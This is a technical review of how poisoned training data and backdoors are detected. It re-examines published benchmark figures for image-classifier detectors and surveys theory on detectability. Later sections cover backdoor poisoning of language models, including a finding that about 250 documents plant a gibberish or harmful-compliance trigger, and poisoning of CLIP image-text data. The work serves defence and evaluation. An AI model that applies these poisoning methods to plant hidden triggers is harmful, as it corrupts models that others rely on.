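At a 5% poisoning rate, CIFAR-10 contains 2,500 poisoned images. With *b* = 1.5, a detector flags 3,750 images. In the ASSET test, spectral signatures caught 99.8% of the Blended images, or 2,495, so the other 1,255 flagged images were clean. That is 2.64% of the 47,500 clean images, which matches the false-positive rate that Pan and colleagues report. The same calculation reproduces their figures for spectral signatures and ABL on all seven attacks, and for SPECTRE on every attack except BadNets. There, the paper reports 0.28% for SPECTRE, but the calculation gives 2.8%, so the decimal point is probably misplaced.

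These false-positive rates therefore add no information to the detection rates, because they follow from the tester's choice of *b*. Precision also depends on *b*. It equals TPR ÷ *b*, so it cannot exceed 67% when *b* is 1.5.

Qi and colleagues also used a factor of 1.5, but they followed the original design of spectral signatures and removed 1.5 times the number of poisoned images from every class. With 150 poisoned images, this removes at least 2,100 clean ones, or 4.2%. For WaNet at a 5% poisoning rate, the budget reached its limit of half of each class, and spectral signatures flagged 48% of all clean images. SPECTRE used the same budget per class, but only on the five most suspicious classes.

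SPECTRE had a much easier task in the SCR test. Yang and colleagues gave it the target class and let it remove exactly as many images as the attacker had poisoned, so *b* was 1. One table entry is again inconsistent with the formula. The false-positive rate for COMBAT, a clean-label attack, is listed as 32.90%, but the removal budget allows only 3.29%. Correcting it lowers SPECTRE's average false-positive rate from 3.1% to 0.6%.

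WaNet makes the differences easy to see:

| Test | Poisoning rate | SPECTRE's budget | Detection rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confusion training | 5% | 1.5 times the poison from each of five classes, up to half of each class | 88.7% | 22.7% |
| ASSET | 10% | 1.5 times the poison in total | 1.0% | 16.6% |
| SCR | 5% | The exact number, from the known target class | 53.6% | 2.4% |

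SPECTRE did best in the test that let it discard about 13,000 images, a quarter of the dataset. None of these removal budgets is available to a real defender. With Qi and colleagues' settings, spectral signatures discarded 15% of the images in unpoisoned CIFAR-10, and SPECTRE discarded 7.5%. Those percentages correspond to a guess of 500 poisoned images.

Thresholds cause similar discrepancies in methods without a budget. Activation clustering flagged 32% of clean images in the ASSET test but 3.7% in the confusion-training test, where Qi and colleagues discarded a group only if it held less than 35% of its class. The 32% rate is roughly what a defender would get by discarding the smaller group in every class, whatever its size. STRIP flagged about 10% in the same test because the testers chose that rate in advance. SAM-Beatrix flagged between 5.00% and 5.07% of clean images in every test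 on three datasets, so its rate probably reflects a fixed setting too.

Even under the same evaluation rules, a detector with a good average on CIFAR-10 may do worse on other images. In Qi and colleagues' comparison, SPECTRE's average detection rate was 95.3% on CIFAR-10 but 48.3% on traffic signs, where it missed all the poison in four of nine attacks. Qi and colleagues also ran a frequency-based detector, using a classifier its developers had already trained, and it flagged 0.8% of unpoisoned CIFAR-10 images and 34.4% of unpoisoned traffic signs.

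### Precision depends on how rare the poison is

Neither rate says how likely a flagged image is to be poisoned. That also depends on the poisoning rate *p*:

precision = TPR × *p* ÷ (TPR × *p* + FPR × (1 − *p*))

Suppose a detector catches all the poison and wrongly flags 1% of clean images:

| Poisoning rate | Poisoned images in 50,000 | Clean images flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5,000 | 450 | 92% |
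| 5% | 2,500 | 475 | 84% |
| 1% | 500 | 495 | 50% |
| 0.3% | 150 | 499 | 23% |
| 0.05% | 25 | 500 | 5% |

For BadNets at a 1% poisoning rate, SCR's precision was about 49%. Confusion training caught almost as much of the poison (95.2%, or 476 images) but also flagged 4.00% of clean images (1,980), so its precision was 19%. SPECTRE's precision and detection rate were both 94.8%. They were identical because its budget equaled the number of poisoned images, so each one it missed meant one wrongly flagged clean image.

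On Narcissus, ASSET's false-positive rate was only 0.34%, but that still means it flagged about 170 clean images along with the 23 poisoned ones. Roughly one in eight flagged images was poisoned.

Whether this matters depends on what the defender does next. A model retrained after discarding 170 of 50,000 images was as accurate as one trained on all of them. Unlearning the same images would be riskier, since seven in eight of them are ordinary pictures. Checking them by hand would be quick but might not help, because Narcissus leaves the labels correct and its noise is hard to see.

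A low overall false-positive rate can also mask a high rate in one class. SCR flags images only in classes it identifies as suspicious. If it identified only the target class in the BadNets test, the roughly 505 clean images it flagged made up about 10% of that class's clean images. In its worst case, the source-specific attack TaCT, the false-positive rate of 5.94% amounts to about 2,900 clean images. If these also came from the target class, SCR discarded more than half of that class's clean images.

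Yang and colleagues measured the effect by retraining. They compared SCR with an "oracle" that removed exactly the poisoned images and with a control that randomly removed as many images from each class as SCR did. The figures are percentages averaged over the attacks.

| Dataset and filter | ASR after retraining | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on the target class |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, random | 93.56 | 94.58 | 92.55 |
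| CIFAR-10, SCR | 0.54 | 94.61 | 92.95 |
| CIFAR-10, oracle | 1.11 | 94.87 | 95.26 |
| CIFAR-100, random | 66.52 | 74.34 | 74.78 |
| CIFAR-100, SCR | 0.08 | 74.75 | 86.33 |
| CIFAR-100, oracle | 0.20 | 74.62 | 89.89 |
| Tiny ImageNet, random | 59.59 | 62.87 | 67.56 |
| Tiny ImageNet, SCR | 0.12 | 63.11 | 85.78 |
| Tiny ImageNet, oracle | 1.12 | 62.98 | 88.22 |

The random control rules out the possibility that a smaller target class is enough to weaken the backdoor. SCR's overall accuracy is within 0.3 percentage points of the oracle's on every dataset, but its target-class accuracy is 2.3 to 3.6 points lower, a loss that barely affects the average over all classes.

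### How many missed images are enough?

Qi and colleagues count a detector as successful if it catches more than 80% of the poisoned samples, and Yang and colleagues use the same threshold to mark failures. In the running example, a detector could meet this threshold and still leave nearly 100 poisoned images in the dataset.

Pan and colleagues therefore counted the images that remained after filtering. They treat more than 30 as a failure because they found that this many still allowed an ASR above 30%. Each cell gives the count for BadNets, then for Blended.

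| Images poisoned | Spectral signatures | SPECTRE | Beatrix | ABL | Confusion training | ASSET |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 25 / 25 | 23 / 25 | 13 / 22 | 7 / 19 | 1 / 2 | 0 / 4 |
| 500 | 37 / 86 | 23 / 44 | 13 / 53 | 32 / 41 | 0 / 16 | 17 / 2 |
| 2,500 | 109 / 6 | 109 / 5 | 155 / 803 | 365 / 1,023 | 20 / 33 | 13 / 0 |
| 10,000 | 817 / 226 | 170 / 27 | 113 / 31 | 4,590 / 4,965 | 16 / 3,659 | 7 / 13 |
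| 25,000 | 7,963 / 9,568 | 158 / 1,023 | 264 / 2,386 | 1,944 / 13,959 | 25,000 / 25,000 | 4 / 8 |

Only ASSET missed 30 or fewer poisoned images in all ten tests. Pan and colleagues conclude that most other detectors work better when there is little poison, but that conclusion depends on counting the missed images rather than measuring the share missed. When there are only 25 poisoned images, every detector stays under the limit of 30, including spectral signatures, which missed all 25.

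The count for ABL on Blended at 5% also conflicts with the paper's main results. A detection rate of 93.4% would leave 165 poisoned images undetected, but the count is 1,023. If the count is right, ABL's average detection rate in the ASSET test is 55.5% instead of 60.4%.

The number of images needed varies too widely between attacks for a single limit to fit them all. The examples below combine results from Pan and colleagues with two from Qi and colleagues, for Blended and Adaptive-Patch. The numbers of images left after detection follow from the published detection rates.

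| Attack | Images poisoned | Images left and resulting ASR | A case with more images left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narcissus | 25 | 2 left, 9.7% | 22 left, 90.4% |
| Blended | 150 | 10 left, 7.1% | 14 left, 33.7% |
| Adaptive-Patch | 150 | 33 left, 1.1% | 52 left, 98.5% |
| ISSBA | 500 | 22 left, 1.6% | 224 left, 30.6% |
| BadNets | 2,500 | 13 left, 2.7% | 110 left, 48.4% |
| WaNet | 5,000 | 890 left, 2.1% | 3,595 left, 90.2% |

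A detection rate of 82.2% was more than enough against WaNet, but 90.7% was not enough against Blended. The jump for Adaptive-Patch is surprisingly large for a difference of 19 images. The two results come from different detectors (SPECTRE and the frequency detector), and the images that a detector misses are not a random sample. The images that the frequency detector missed may have carried an especially effective form of the trigger.

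One result in the ASSET paper looks like an error. SPECTRE caught 499 of the 500 label-consistent poisoned images (99.8%), but the paper reports an attack success rate (ASR) of 100% after retraining. Spectral signatures missed 99 images from the same attack, and the ASR fell to 10.6%. One remaining image is very unlikely to have had a larger effect than 99. SPECTRE's ASR and clean accuracy for this attack exactly match those of the undefended model, so the entry may have been copied from that row, or the model may have been trained on unfiltered data. If the true ASR was close to zero, SPECTRE's average ASR after retraining would be about 37% instead of 50.9%.

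After filtering with ASSET, the average attack success rate was 2.65% and the highest was 9.68%. After filtering with confusion training, the average was 19.9%, mostly because the Narcissus attack still succeeded 100% of the time. The Blended attack also still succeeded 31.3% of the time, even though confusion training had detected 98.1% of its poisoned images.

### Benchmarks from other teams

A benchmark run by people with no detector of their own would settle some of these disagreements. The largest public benchmark, *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), is only a partial substitute. It reports 11,492 attack-defence pairings, covering four datasets, four networks and five poisoning rates from 0.1% to 10%. Its software includes activation clustering, spectral signatures, SCAn, Beatrix, SPECTRE, STRIP and AGPD, which several of the same researchers developed, but not ASSET or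 confusion training.

The benchmark's five metrics all describe the finished model, so none of them is a detection rate or a false-positive rate. One is the defence effectiveness rate, which combines the fall in ASR with the fall in clean accuracy:

DER = (fall in ASR − fall in clean accuracy + 1) ÷ 2

If the ASR or accuracy rises, that change counts as zero. A defence that changes neither scores 0.5. One that cuts the ASR from 100% to 0% and lowers accuracy by ten points scores 0.95. The score is the same whether a filter discarded 500 images or 20,000, as long as the retrained model performs equally well.

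The results still give some indication of how much poison the defences missed. For activation clustering, spectral signatures, D-ST and DBD, the ASR after the defence mostly rose with the poisoning rate. Wu and colleagues suggest that filters are likely to miss more poisoned images when there are more to find, which fits the counts from the ASSET test. Most defences struggled with Blended on all four datasets, even though it is one of the oldest attacks. Most defences also did worse on Tiny ImageNet than on the three datasets of smaller images.

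Qi and colleagues likewise judged training-time defences by their final ASR. They had ABL isolate only 0.1% of CIFAR-10, since their attacks used much less poison than ABL's developers had assumed. ABL left an ASR above 95% on five of eleven attacks. One of the five was Adaptive-Patch, at 99.9%. In another team's test, with a poisoning rate of 5%, ABL had reduced that attack's ASR to 4.77%. DBD kept the ASR at or below 4.4% on eight of the eleven attacks but left between 49.8% and 89.8% on the other three. Against Blended, DBD left an ASR of 4.4%, whereas Zhao and Wressnegger measured 99.91% at a poisoning rate of 10%.

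Lin and colleagues, who tested detectors on CIFAR-10 with classes of unequal size, ran a similar BadNets test on handwritten digits. The figures are detection rate / false-positive rate in per cent. SCALE-UP is a detector based on scaled prediction consistency.

| Largest class to smallest | Activation clustering | ASSET | SCALE-UP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 1 | 61.8 / 10.4 | 88.1 / 38.0 | 98.9 / 17.5 |
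| 10 to 1 | 57.2 / 8.9 | 97.5 / 53.1 | 100 / 56.8 |
| 100 to 1 | 31.5 / 0.8 | 33.3 / 52.7 | 100 / 84.3 |
| 200 to 1 | 0.1 / 0.1 | 0 / 0 | 0.1 / 0.2 |

At 100 to 1, SCALE-UP detected all the poisoned data but also flagged 84.3% of the clean digits, which makes its detection rate useless. ASSET's false-positive rate at 2 to 1 was 38%, far above its highest rate of 8.1% in the original comparison with other detectors. The 38% rate agrees with Lin and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results at the same ratio, though both sets of results come from their own runs of ASSET.

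### Comparisons that are missing

None of the three comparisons includes both ASSET and SCR. The SCR paper's tests omit Narcissus, the attack that distinguished ASSET from other defences, and the ASSET paper's tests omit Adaptive-Blend and TaCT, two of the attacks on which SCR did much better than several of its competitors. HARVEY is in none of the three, and its own tests compare it only with other training-time defences.

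There has also been little testing at the lowest poisoning rates. Yang and colleagues never used fewer than 500 poisoned images on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, they tested one attack with only 50, and SCR detected all of them with a false-positive rate of 0.11%. That attack, BAAT, changes a meaningful attribute of the picture instead of adding noise, so the result is weak evidence about how SCR would handle 25 images poisoned by Narcissus.

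## Is there any guarantee that poisoned data can be told from clean data?

Published detection rates cover only tested attacks. A guarantee would also have to cover new ones, and researchers seem to disagree about whether that is possible. Pan and colleagues argue that a perfect detector exists as long as poisoned and clean examples never coincide. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) that without further assumptions, nobody can distinguish a backdoor from an ordinary feature of the data.

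### When a perfect detector exists

Pan and colleagues use Le Cam's bound, a standard result in statistics. It depends on the total variation distance between two distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one set of outcomes. The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never produce the same example. If an example is equally likely to be clean or poisoned, the lowest error rate that any detector can reach is:

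minimum error = ½ × (1 − total variation distance)

For a patch attack, this gives:

- If no clean image contains the patch, the distance is 1 and the minimum error is ½ × (1 − 1) = 0.
- If one clean image in ten looks just like a poisoned one, the distance is 0.9 and the minimum error is ½ × (1 − 0.9) = 5%.

When a tenth of clean images have a patch that makes them look poisoned, the best detector flags every image with a patch and is wrong about that tenth. Its overall error rate is 5% if there are equal numbers of clean and poisoned examples. In the running example, it would flag 4,950 clean images along with the 500 poisoned ones.

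Pan and colleagues reason that adding a trigger moves images outside the clean distribution, so the distance should be 1, provided that poisoned examples do not occur naturally in clean data.

### When a trigger is an ordinary feature

Khaddaj and colleagues built a backdoor by pasting generated pictures of hats onto photographs of cats in ImageNet, leaving the labels unchanged. Models trained on these images were more likely to predict "cat" when the researchers added a hat to a picture from another class. A cat in a hat is unusual but plausible, and its label is correct, so it is not obvious that a detector should flag it.

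An attacker may not even need to change the data, because clean datasets can contain natural features that work like triggers. ImageNet has a tennis ball class, and adding a small tennis ball to a photograph of something else can make a model classify the photograph as "tennis ball". In CIFAR-10, deer antlers have a similar effect.

Guarantees in robust statistics usually depend on a precise description of the clean data, for instance that it follows a bell curve. Khaddaj and colleagues point out that nobody has such a description for photographs. They conclude that every defence must make some assumption about the data or the attack.

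### Why a detector can exist without anyone being able to find it

The two arguments are compatible. The same dataset could contain cats in hats because an attacker pasted the hats on or because a photographer liked cats in hats. All the hat images are poisoned in the first case, and none are in the second. A method that uses only the dataset must give the same answer in both cases, so it is wrong in at least one. Le Cam's bound gives the error of the best detector for two known distributions, but a defender doesn't know the distributions.

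In *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) considered a defender who knows the clean distribution exactly, knows nothing about the attack, and must only decide whether a dataset contains poison. If the distance between clean and poisoned examples is exactly 1, this defender can look for examples that the clean distribution never produces. But if the distance may be as low as 0.999, no detector can guarantee an error rate of 10% or less on images the size of CIFAR-10's unless the training set has more than 10³⁶⁹⁷ examples.

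A simplified case suggests why the number is so large. Suppose that every possible clean image is equally likely, and that the attacker draws poisoned images from a secret thousandth of them. The distance is then 0.999, so someone who knew the secret could classify single images with an error of only 0.05%. To anyone else, each poisoned image could be a clean one. The only clue would be that some images repeat too often, and repeats are extremely rare when there are so many possible images.

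Pichler and colleagues also showed how an attacker can adapt to a particular statistical test. In a small artificial example, they poisoned about half of 150 data points and the test did not detect the poisoning (*p* = 0.24). Their impossibility result rules out a detector that works for every clean distribution and every attack, but a detector could still work well on real photographs against the attacks it was designed for.

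### What trusted clean examples add

A clean reference set gives the defender a sample from one of the two unknown distributions. Blanchard, Lee and Scott (2010), in *Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection*, showed that this turns detection into an ordinary classification problem. Let *p*₀(*x*) and *p*₁(*x*) be the probabilities of an example *x* under the clean and poisoned distributions, and let π be the poisoning rate. Then:

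probability of *x* in the suspect data ÷ probability of *x* in clean data = (1 − π) + π × *p*₁(*x*) ÷ *p*₀(*x*)

The left side rises whenever *p*₁(*x*) ÷ *p*₀(*x*) rises. A classifier that learns to tell the suspect dataset from the clean set therefore ranks examples in the same order as one trained on the true list of poisoned images. The inner loop of ASSET trains a small network to tell the two sets apart.

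The equation describes whole distributions, whereas a defender might have only 1,000 images. If one clean image in a thousand contains a hat, there is a 37% chance that a random set of 1,000 contains none, and a clean image with a hat would then look poisoned. But Pichler and colleagues also proved that a defender with enough clean examples can do almost as well as one who knows both distributions, provided the distributions belong to a family in which it is possible to learn to recognise unfamiliar data.

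Having a set of clean examples isn't enough to determine how much of the training data is poisoned. *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise* (2013) explains that the same mixture can be divided in several ways. For example, if 99% of the images in a dataset look ordinary and 1% have a patch, the dataset could be 1% poison, or it could be 2% poison with half of the poisoned images looking ordinary. The defender needs an extra condition to choose between these possibilities.

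A few trusted examples can help when a dataset has several plausible explanations. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) considers data that is half real and half fake, with both halves the same shape. Nothing in the data indicates which half is real, but an algorithm can return a short list of candidate answers and use verified examples to choose one. Choosing among *m* candidates takes a number of verified examples proportional to log *m*, so 1,000 candidates need about three times as many as ten. The guarantees apply to mathematically simpler problems than training a deep network, such as estimating an average. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) notes that earlier algorithms produced only rough candidates, which limited the accuracy of the final answer.

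The outside information can also come from another model. Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, studied FLIP, an attack that changes 3% of CIFAR-10's labels but none of its images, so only the pairing of image and label can reveal the poison. They checked whether each image's label agreed with those of its nearest neighbours. When they measured nearness with the poisoned model's features, the test did little better than guessing on an attack that turned dogs into cats, with an AUROC of 0.546. The AUROC rose to 0.967 when they used features from DINOv2, a public image network that had never seen the dataset's labels.

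This needs no trusted examples from the dataset, but the defender has to trust DINOv2. Good detection also didn't always produce a safe model. On three of the four class pairs Dey and Islam tested, about a quarter of the attack remained after they filtered the data with their best method and retrained the model.

### What other methods assume

Methods without a clean reference set need an assumption to choose among the possible explanations of a dataset. Khaddaj and colleagues describe most of the assumptions below, and the early-loss assumption comes from ABL.

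| Assumption | Method that relies on it | What can break it |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned and clean examples have separate features | Spectral signatures, SPECTRE | Adaptive-Blend and Adaptive-Patch |
| The model learns poison unusually fast | ABL | Narcissus |
| The trigger is small | Neural Cleanse | A large but natural-looking trigger, such as a hat |
| Poisoned examples do not improve accuracy on clean ones | ISPL (Inverse Self-Paced Learning) | Some clean-label attacks |
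| Common features are enough for good accuracy | Certified voting | Data in which rare features matter |
| The backdoor is the strongest feature | Khaddaj and colleagues' detector | A stronger natural feature |

Certified voting offers a guarantee without identifying the poisoned examples. The defender divides the training set into separate parts, trains a model on each, and takes a vote, so one poisoned example can affect only one model. If an answer leads by 21 votes, ten poisoned examples cannot overturn it, whatever the trigger. This reduces accuracy, because each model is trained on only a small part of the data. Khaddaj and colleagues note that these methods can protect against only a small number of poisoned examples while remaining reasonably accurate.

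### Treating the backdoor as the strongest feature

For their own detector, Khaddaj and colleagues define a feature as any property that an image either has or lacks, such as cat ears or the attacker's patch. Let *g*(*k*) be a model's average margin on images with the feature after training on exactly *k* other images that have it. The margin is the score for the image's label minus the highest score for any other class. The feature's strength is the gain from adding one more such image:

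strength at *k* = *g*(*k* + 1) − *g*(*k*)

A rare dog breed is a strong feature because each new picture of it noticeably helps the model, while grass is a weak one. A successful backdoor must take the margin on patched images from low to high, so the margin has to rise steeply at some point as patched images are added to the training set. Khaddaj and colleagues argue that a natural feature stronger than the attacker's trigger would make a better trigger, and a defence would then have no reason to single out the attacker's.

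The defender doesn't know which feature to measure, so the method first estimates how each training image affects every other. It trains 100,000 models on random halves of the dataset. For each image *z*, it then finds one weight per training image, such that adding up the weights of the images in a half predicts the model's margin on *z*. The strength of a feature is approximately:

average, over images *z* with the feature, of (mean weight of images with the feature − mean weight of images without it)

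Patched images help a model fit each other's labels, so they should form a group with large weights on one another. Khaddaj and colleagues proved that the poisoned images are the best-scoring group of their size if the backdoor is the strongest feature by a large enough gap and the weights predict margins accurately enough.

Finding that group exactly would take too long, and the defender would need to know its size. The practical version tries ten sizes between 10 and 5,120. For each size, it starts from 1,000 random groups and improves them by swapping images in and out. Images that often appear in the final groups get high scores, and the defender removes the highest-scoring ones. Khaddaj and colleagues removed 10% of the dataset in all but one of their experiments.

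Khaddaj and colleagues ran eight experiments on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-9, a small image network. All figures are percentages. The "assumption" column gives the AUROC when they calculated strength from the true list of poisoned images, which tests whether the backdoor stood out. The next column gives the detector's own AUROC.

| Attack and poisoning rate | Assumption | Detector | ASR before | ASR after | ASR after ISPL |
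|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Dirty-label, 1.5 | 99.9 | 94.3 | 87.94 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| 2. Dirty-label, 5 | 60.9 | 92.25 | 96.38 | 1.44 | 0.67 |
| 3. Dirty-label, 1.5 | 98.0 | 74.4 | 50.49 | 1.18 | 0.58 |
| 4. Dirty-label, 5 | 97.7 | 80.2 | 99.21 | 2.30 | 0.75 |
| 5. Clean-label, 1.5 | 99.9 | 93.4 | 15.66 | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| 6. Clean-label, 5 | 99.9 | 93.2 | 58.57 | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| 7. Clean-label without added noise, 5 | 97.0 | 91.1 | 26.09 | 3.56 | 9.90 |
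| 8. Clean-label without added noise, 10 | 98.3 | 95.5 | 50.62 | 3.42 | 26.07 |

The assumption failed in experiment 2. A random half of that dataset contained about 1,250 poisoned images. The curve had risen steeply at smaller numbers, and by 1,250 the model had fully learned the trigger, so one more poisoned image made no difference. When Khaddaj and colleagues trained on random 30% subsets instead, the figure in the "assumption" column rose from 60.9% to 99.34%, and the detector's results in the table use this setting. They used the true list of poisoned images to diagnose the problem, and a real defender would not have that list. They also removed 20% of the dataset in this experiment instead of 10%, because it contained more poison.

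In experiment 3, the assumption held but the search often missed the right group, so the detector's AUROC was only 74.4%. Removing the top 10% still reduced the attack success rate to 1.18%.

ISPL left a lower ASR than the strongest-feature detector in six of the eight experiments and kept a higher clean accuracy in all of them. The detector left a lower ASR only on the clean-label attacks without added noise. It lowered clean accuracy by 1.6 to 3.3 points. At a poisoning rate of 1.5%, at most 750 of the 5,000 images it removed were poisoned, so it discarded at least 8.6% of the clean data. Training the 100,000 models took about a day on 16 graphics cards for each experiment.

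None of the experiments used Narcissus or an attack designed to evade this detector. The method also needs a removal budget. With a budget of 10%, it would discard 5,000 images even from a clean CIFAR-10. If it worked as intended, these would be the images with the strongest natural features, which could include rare but useful ones.

### When filtering can succeed

A model can learn a backdoor only if it can learn a rule that ordinary data doesn't constrain. In *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, Manoj and Blum (2021) measure this ability by memorization capacity, the number of separate groups of unusual inputs to which a type of model can give arbitrary labels while still classifying all ordinary data correctly.

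A linear classifier multiplies each pixel's brightness by a weight and adds up the results. If clean images have three pixels and the third is always black, which counts as zero, the third weight has no effect on them and can take any value. An attacker can use that weight for a backdoor triggered by lighting up the third pixel. More generally, if the inputs have *d* dimensions and clean data occupies only *s* of them, the memorization capacity is at least *d* − *s*.

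Manoj and Blum proved that, in their setting, a backdoor attack is possible exactly when the model has at least one unit of this capacity for patched images. The number of poisoned examples their proof requires depends on the model's complexity, not on the amount of clean data, so the poisoning rate can be tiny. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) proves that a single poisoned example can be enough under certain conditions, but does not study whether a defender could detect it.

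Manoj and Blum also found conditions under which a defender can recognise a poisoned dataset. Suppose the defender knows every change the attacker might make, and none of these changes alters an image's true label. The defender then trains a model to give the same answer under all of them. The model must therefore answer "frog" for a clean frog image even with the patch added, but the patched frogs in the training set are labelled "airplane". With enough poisoned examples, no model can fit both labels, and the defender can detect the poisoning from the loss that remains after training. In a test on handwritten digits, this loss rose with the share of poisoned images.

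Under similar conditions, Manoj and Blum proved that filtering out enough poison and training a backdoor-resistant model are nearly equivalent problems. A good filter leads to a resistant model when at most a third of the data is poisoned. Conversely, when at most a sixth is poisoned, a training method that tolerates twice the actual share of poison leads to a good filter. A method that never sorts the images, such as CBD, therefore still faces the basic difficulty of filtering.

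These proofs cover two-class problems with mislabelled poison, and the required training may be too slow to carry out. They also need a list of the possible changes, and the guarantee does not cover any change missing from that list, such as adding a hat.

In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) proved that a defender with enough labelled examples can learn any trigger rule that reaches the model only through the labels of poisoned examples, as in ordinary dirty-label attacks. If training on a certain number of these examples teaches the model the rule, a defender with as many can learn it by running the same training. An attacker therefore cannot make such a rule impossible to work out in the way that a digital signature is impossible to forge without the secret key.

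The theorem does not cover a dishonest trainer who plants a backdoor by other means. For that threat, *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) constructs backdoors that are undetectable even from a model's full weights. The theorem also assumes that the defender already has examples correctly marked as triggered or not, but someone filtering a training set lacks those marks. Kaneko suggests that defenders could get them by probing the model for bad behaviour or by investigating an attack after it has happened.

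## Does data-level detection work for language models and web-scale data?

An image classifier picks one label from a fixed list, while a language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each from a vocabulary of tens of thousands. Developers usually pretrain a language model on a vast collection of documents, mostly from the web, and then fine-tune it on a much smaller set of example questions and answers. An attacker can poison the data for either stage.

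Many detectors for image classifiers can't be applied directly to language models. Activation clustering, spectral signatures and SCR examine one class at a time, but documents have no classes. The defender has to search the whole dataset at once, where poison is harder to find because it is rarer. In the running example, it was nine times as common in the target class as in the data overall. The attacker also doesn't need the trigger to produce one fixed answer. A trigger might make the model write gibberish, switch to another language or comply with a request it would normally refuse. STRIP and SPC check how a class prediction changes, but a long free-text answer has no direct equivalent to that prediction. *Gracefully Filtering Backdoor Samples for Generative Large Language Models without Retraining* (Wu, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) describes defences that rely on a classifier's short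 list of outputs as impractical for models that generate text.

Internal features and loss are still available in language models, which compute features for each document and a cross-entropy loss for each token. However, ABL ranks images by loss after 20 epochs, whereas pretraining typically passes over each document once or a few times. A defender could compare a document's loss before and after training, but could not track it over many epochs. Averaging the loss over a document can also hide the poison. If a poisoned answer has 200 ordinary tokens and ten malicious ones, the malicious ones make up less than 5% of the tokens averaged.

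### How many poisoned documents are enough?

If an attack needed a fixed poisoning rate, poisoning would become harder as training sets grew. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by training models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. The main tests trained each model on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common ratio for efficient use of computing power. The training data included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, which taught the model to write gibberish after a trigger phrase.

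The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 documents, even though the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. It did not work with 100 documents. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the training text for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, where the backdoor made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct comply with harmful requests. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the number of clean examples rose from 1,000 to 100,000.

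These backdoors produced fairly simple behaviour, and the tests did not show whether the number stays constant for models much larger than 13 billion parameters. In a separate experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor that made the model switch from English to German. The experiments did not test whether backdoors planted in pretraining survive the safety training that normally follows.

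Detection has very low precision at this scale because the number of poisoned documents stays constant as the dataset grows. If clean documents average about 1,680 tokens, as the poisoned ones do, the 13-billion-parameter model trains on about 155 million documents. The table shows the result if a detector catches all 250 poisoned documents and wrongly flags 1% of the clean ones.

| Documents in the training set | Clean documents flagged | Poisoned share of flagged documents | FPR needed for half the flagged documents to be poisoned |
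|---|---|---|---|
| 7.1 million (600-million-parameter model) | 71,000 | 1 in 290 | 0.0035% |
| 155 million (13-billion-parameter model) | 1.5 million | 1 in 6,200 | 0.00016% |
| 1 billion | 10 million | 1 in 40,000 | 0.000025% |

Nobody can read 1.5 million flagged documents to find 250 poisoned ones, and unlearning all of them would mostly remove ordinary knowledge. Discarding them may do little harm, since 99% of the data remains, unless the false positives are mostly in a rare language or about a rare subject.

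The detection rate a filter needs also depends on how many documents the attacker plants. A filter that catches 60% of 250 poisoned documents leaves 100, which failed to backdoor the models in these tests. If the attacker plants 2,500, the filter must catch 96% to leave 100, and 2,500 documents are still only 0.0016% of the largest model's training text.

### Finding outliers in image-text data

Web-scale image collections usually come with captions instead of class labels. Contrastive language-image pretraining (CLIP) trains an image network and a text network together so that an image and its caption get similar features. In *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) trained CLIP models on the 2.3 million image-caption pairs they could still download from CC3M, a web dataset. Poisoning 0.01% of the pairs, or about 230, gave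 an attack success rate of 100% when the trigger was a patch and the image network was ResNet-50. Their other attacks poisoned up to 0.1% of the pairs.

Their detectors use this rarity. Poisoned images share a trigger, so their features lie close together and far from those of clean images. In the whole dataset they form a cluster, which some earlier detectors look for. But if a random batch of 1,024 images contains one poisoned image, there is a 90% chance that the other 1,023 are all clean, which leaves the poisoned image with no close neighbours in the batch.

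The defender first trains a CLIP model on the suspect data, then compares each image with a random batch of 2,048 pairs. The simplest score, called *k*-dist, is the distance to the image's 16th nearest neighbour. A second score, the simplified local outlier factor (SLOF), allows for some regions being sparser than others:

SLOF(*x*) = average, over the 16 nearest neighbours *y*, of (*k*-dist of *x* ÷ *k*-dist of *y*)

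If an image's 16th-nearest neighbour is 0.9 away and each of its neighbours has a *k*-dist of 0.3, the score is 3. An image that is no more isolated than its neighbours scores about 1. A third score, dimensionality-aware outlier detection (DAO), also adjusts for the number of directions in which nearby data varies.

Huang and colleagues measured the false-positive rate when each detector's threshold let it catch 95% of the poison. ViT-B-16 is an image transformer.

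| Attack | ABL's loss, ResNet-50 | *k*-dist, ResNet-50 | *k*-dist, ViT-B-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 99.48% | 0.32% | 6.23% |
| Blended | 90.01% | 0.03% | 0.07% |
| WaNet | 89.78% | 0.26% | 4.83% |
| Clean-label patch | 87.06% | 12.75% | 84.17% |
| Three triggers with different targets | 93.08% | 5.85% | 68.86% |

ABL's signal fails on CLIP. For the patch attack on ResNet-50, its AUROC was 27.86%, so poisoned images tended to have a higher loss than clean ones. Huang and colleagues note that CLIP's loss for a pair depends on which other pairs are in the same batch, which adds noise. Noise alone would push the AUROC towards 50%, so it doesn't explain why the signal reversed.

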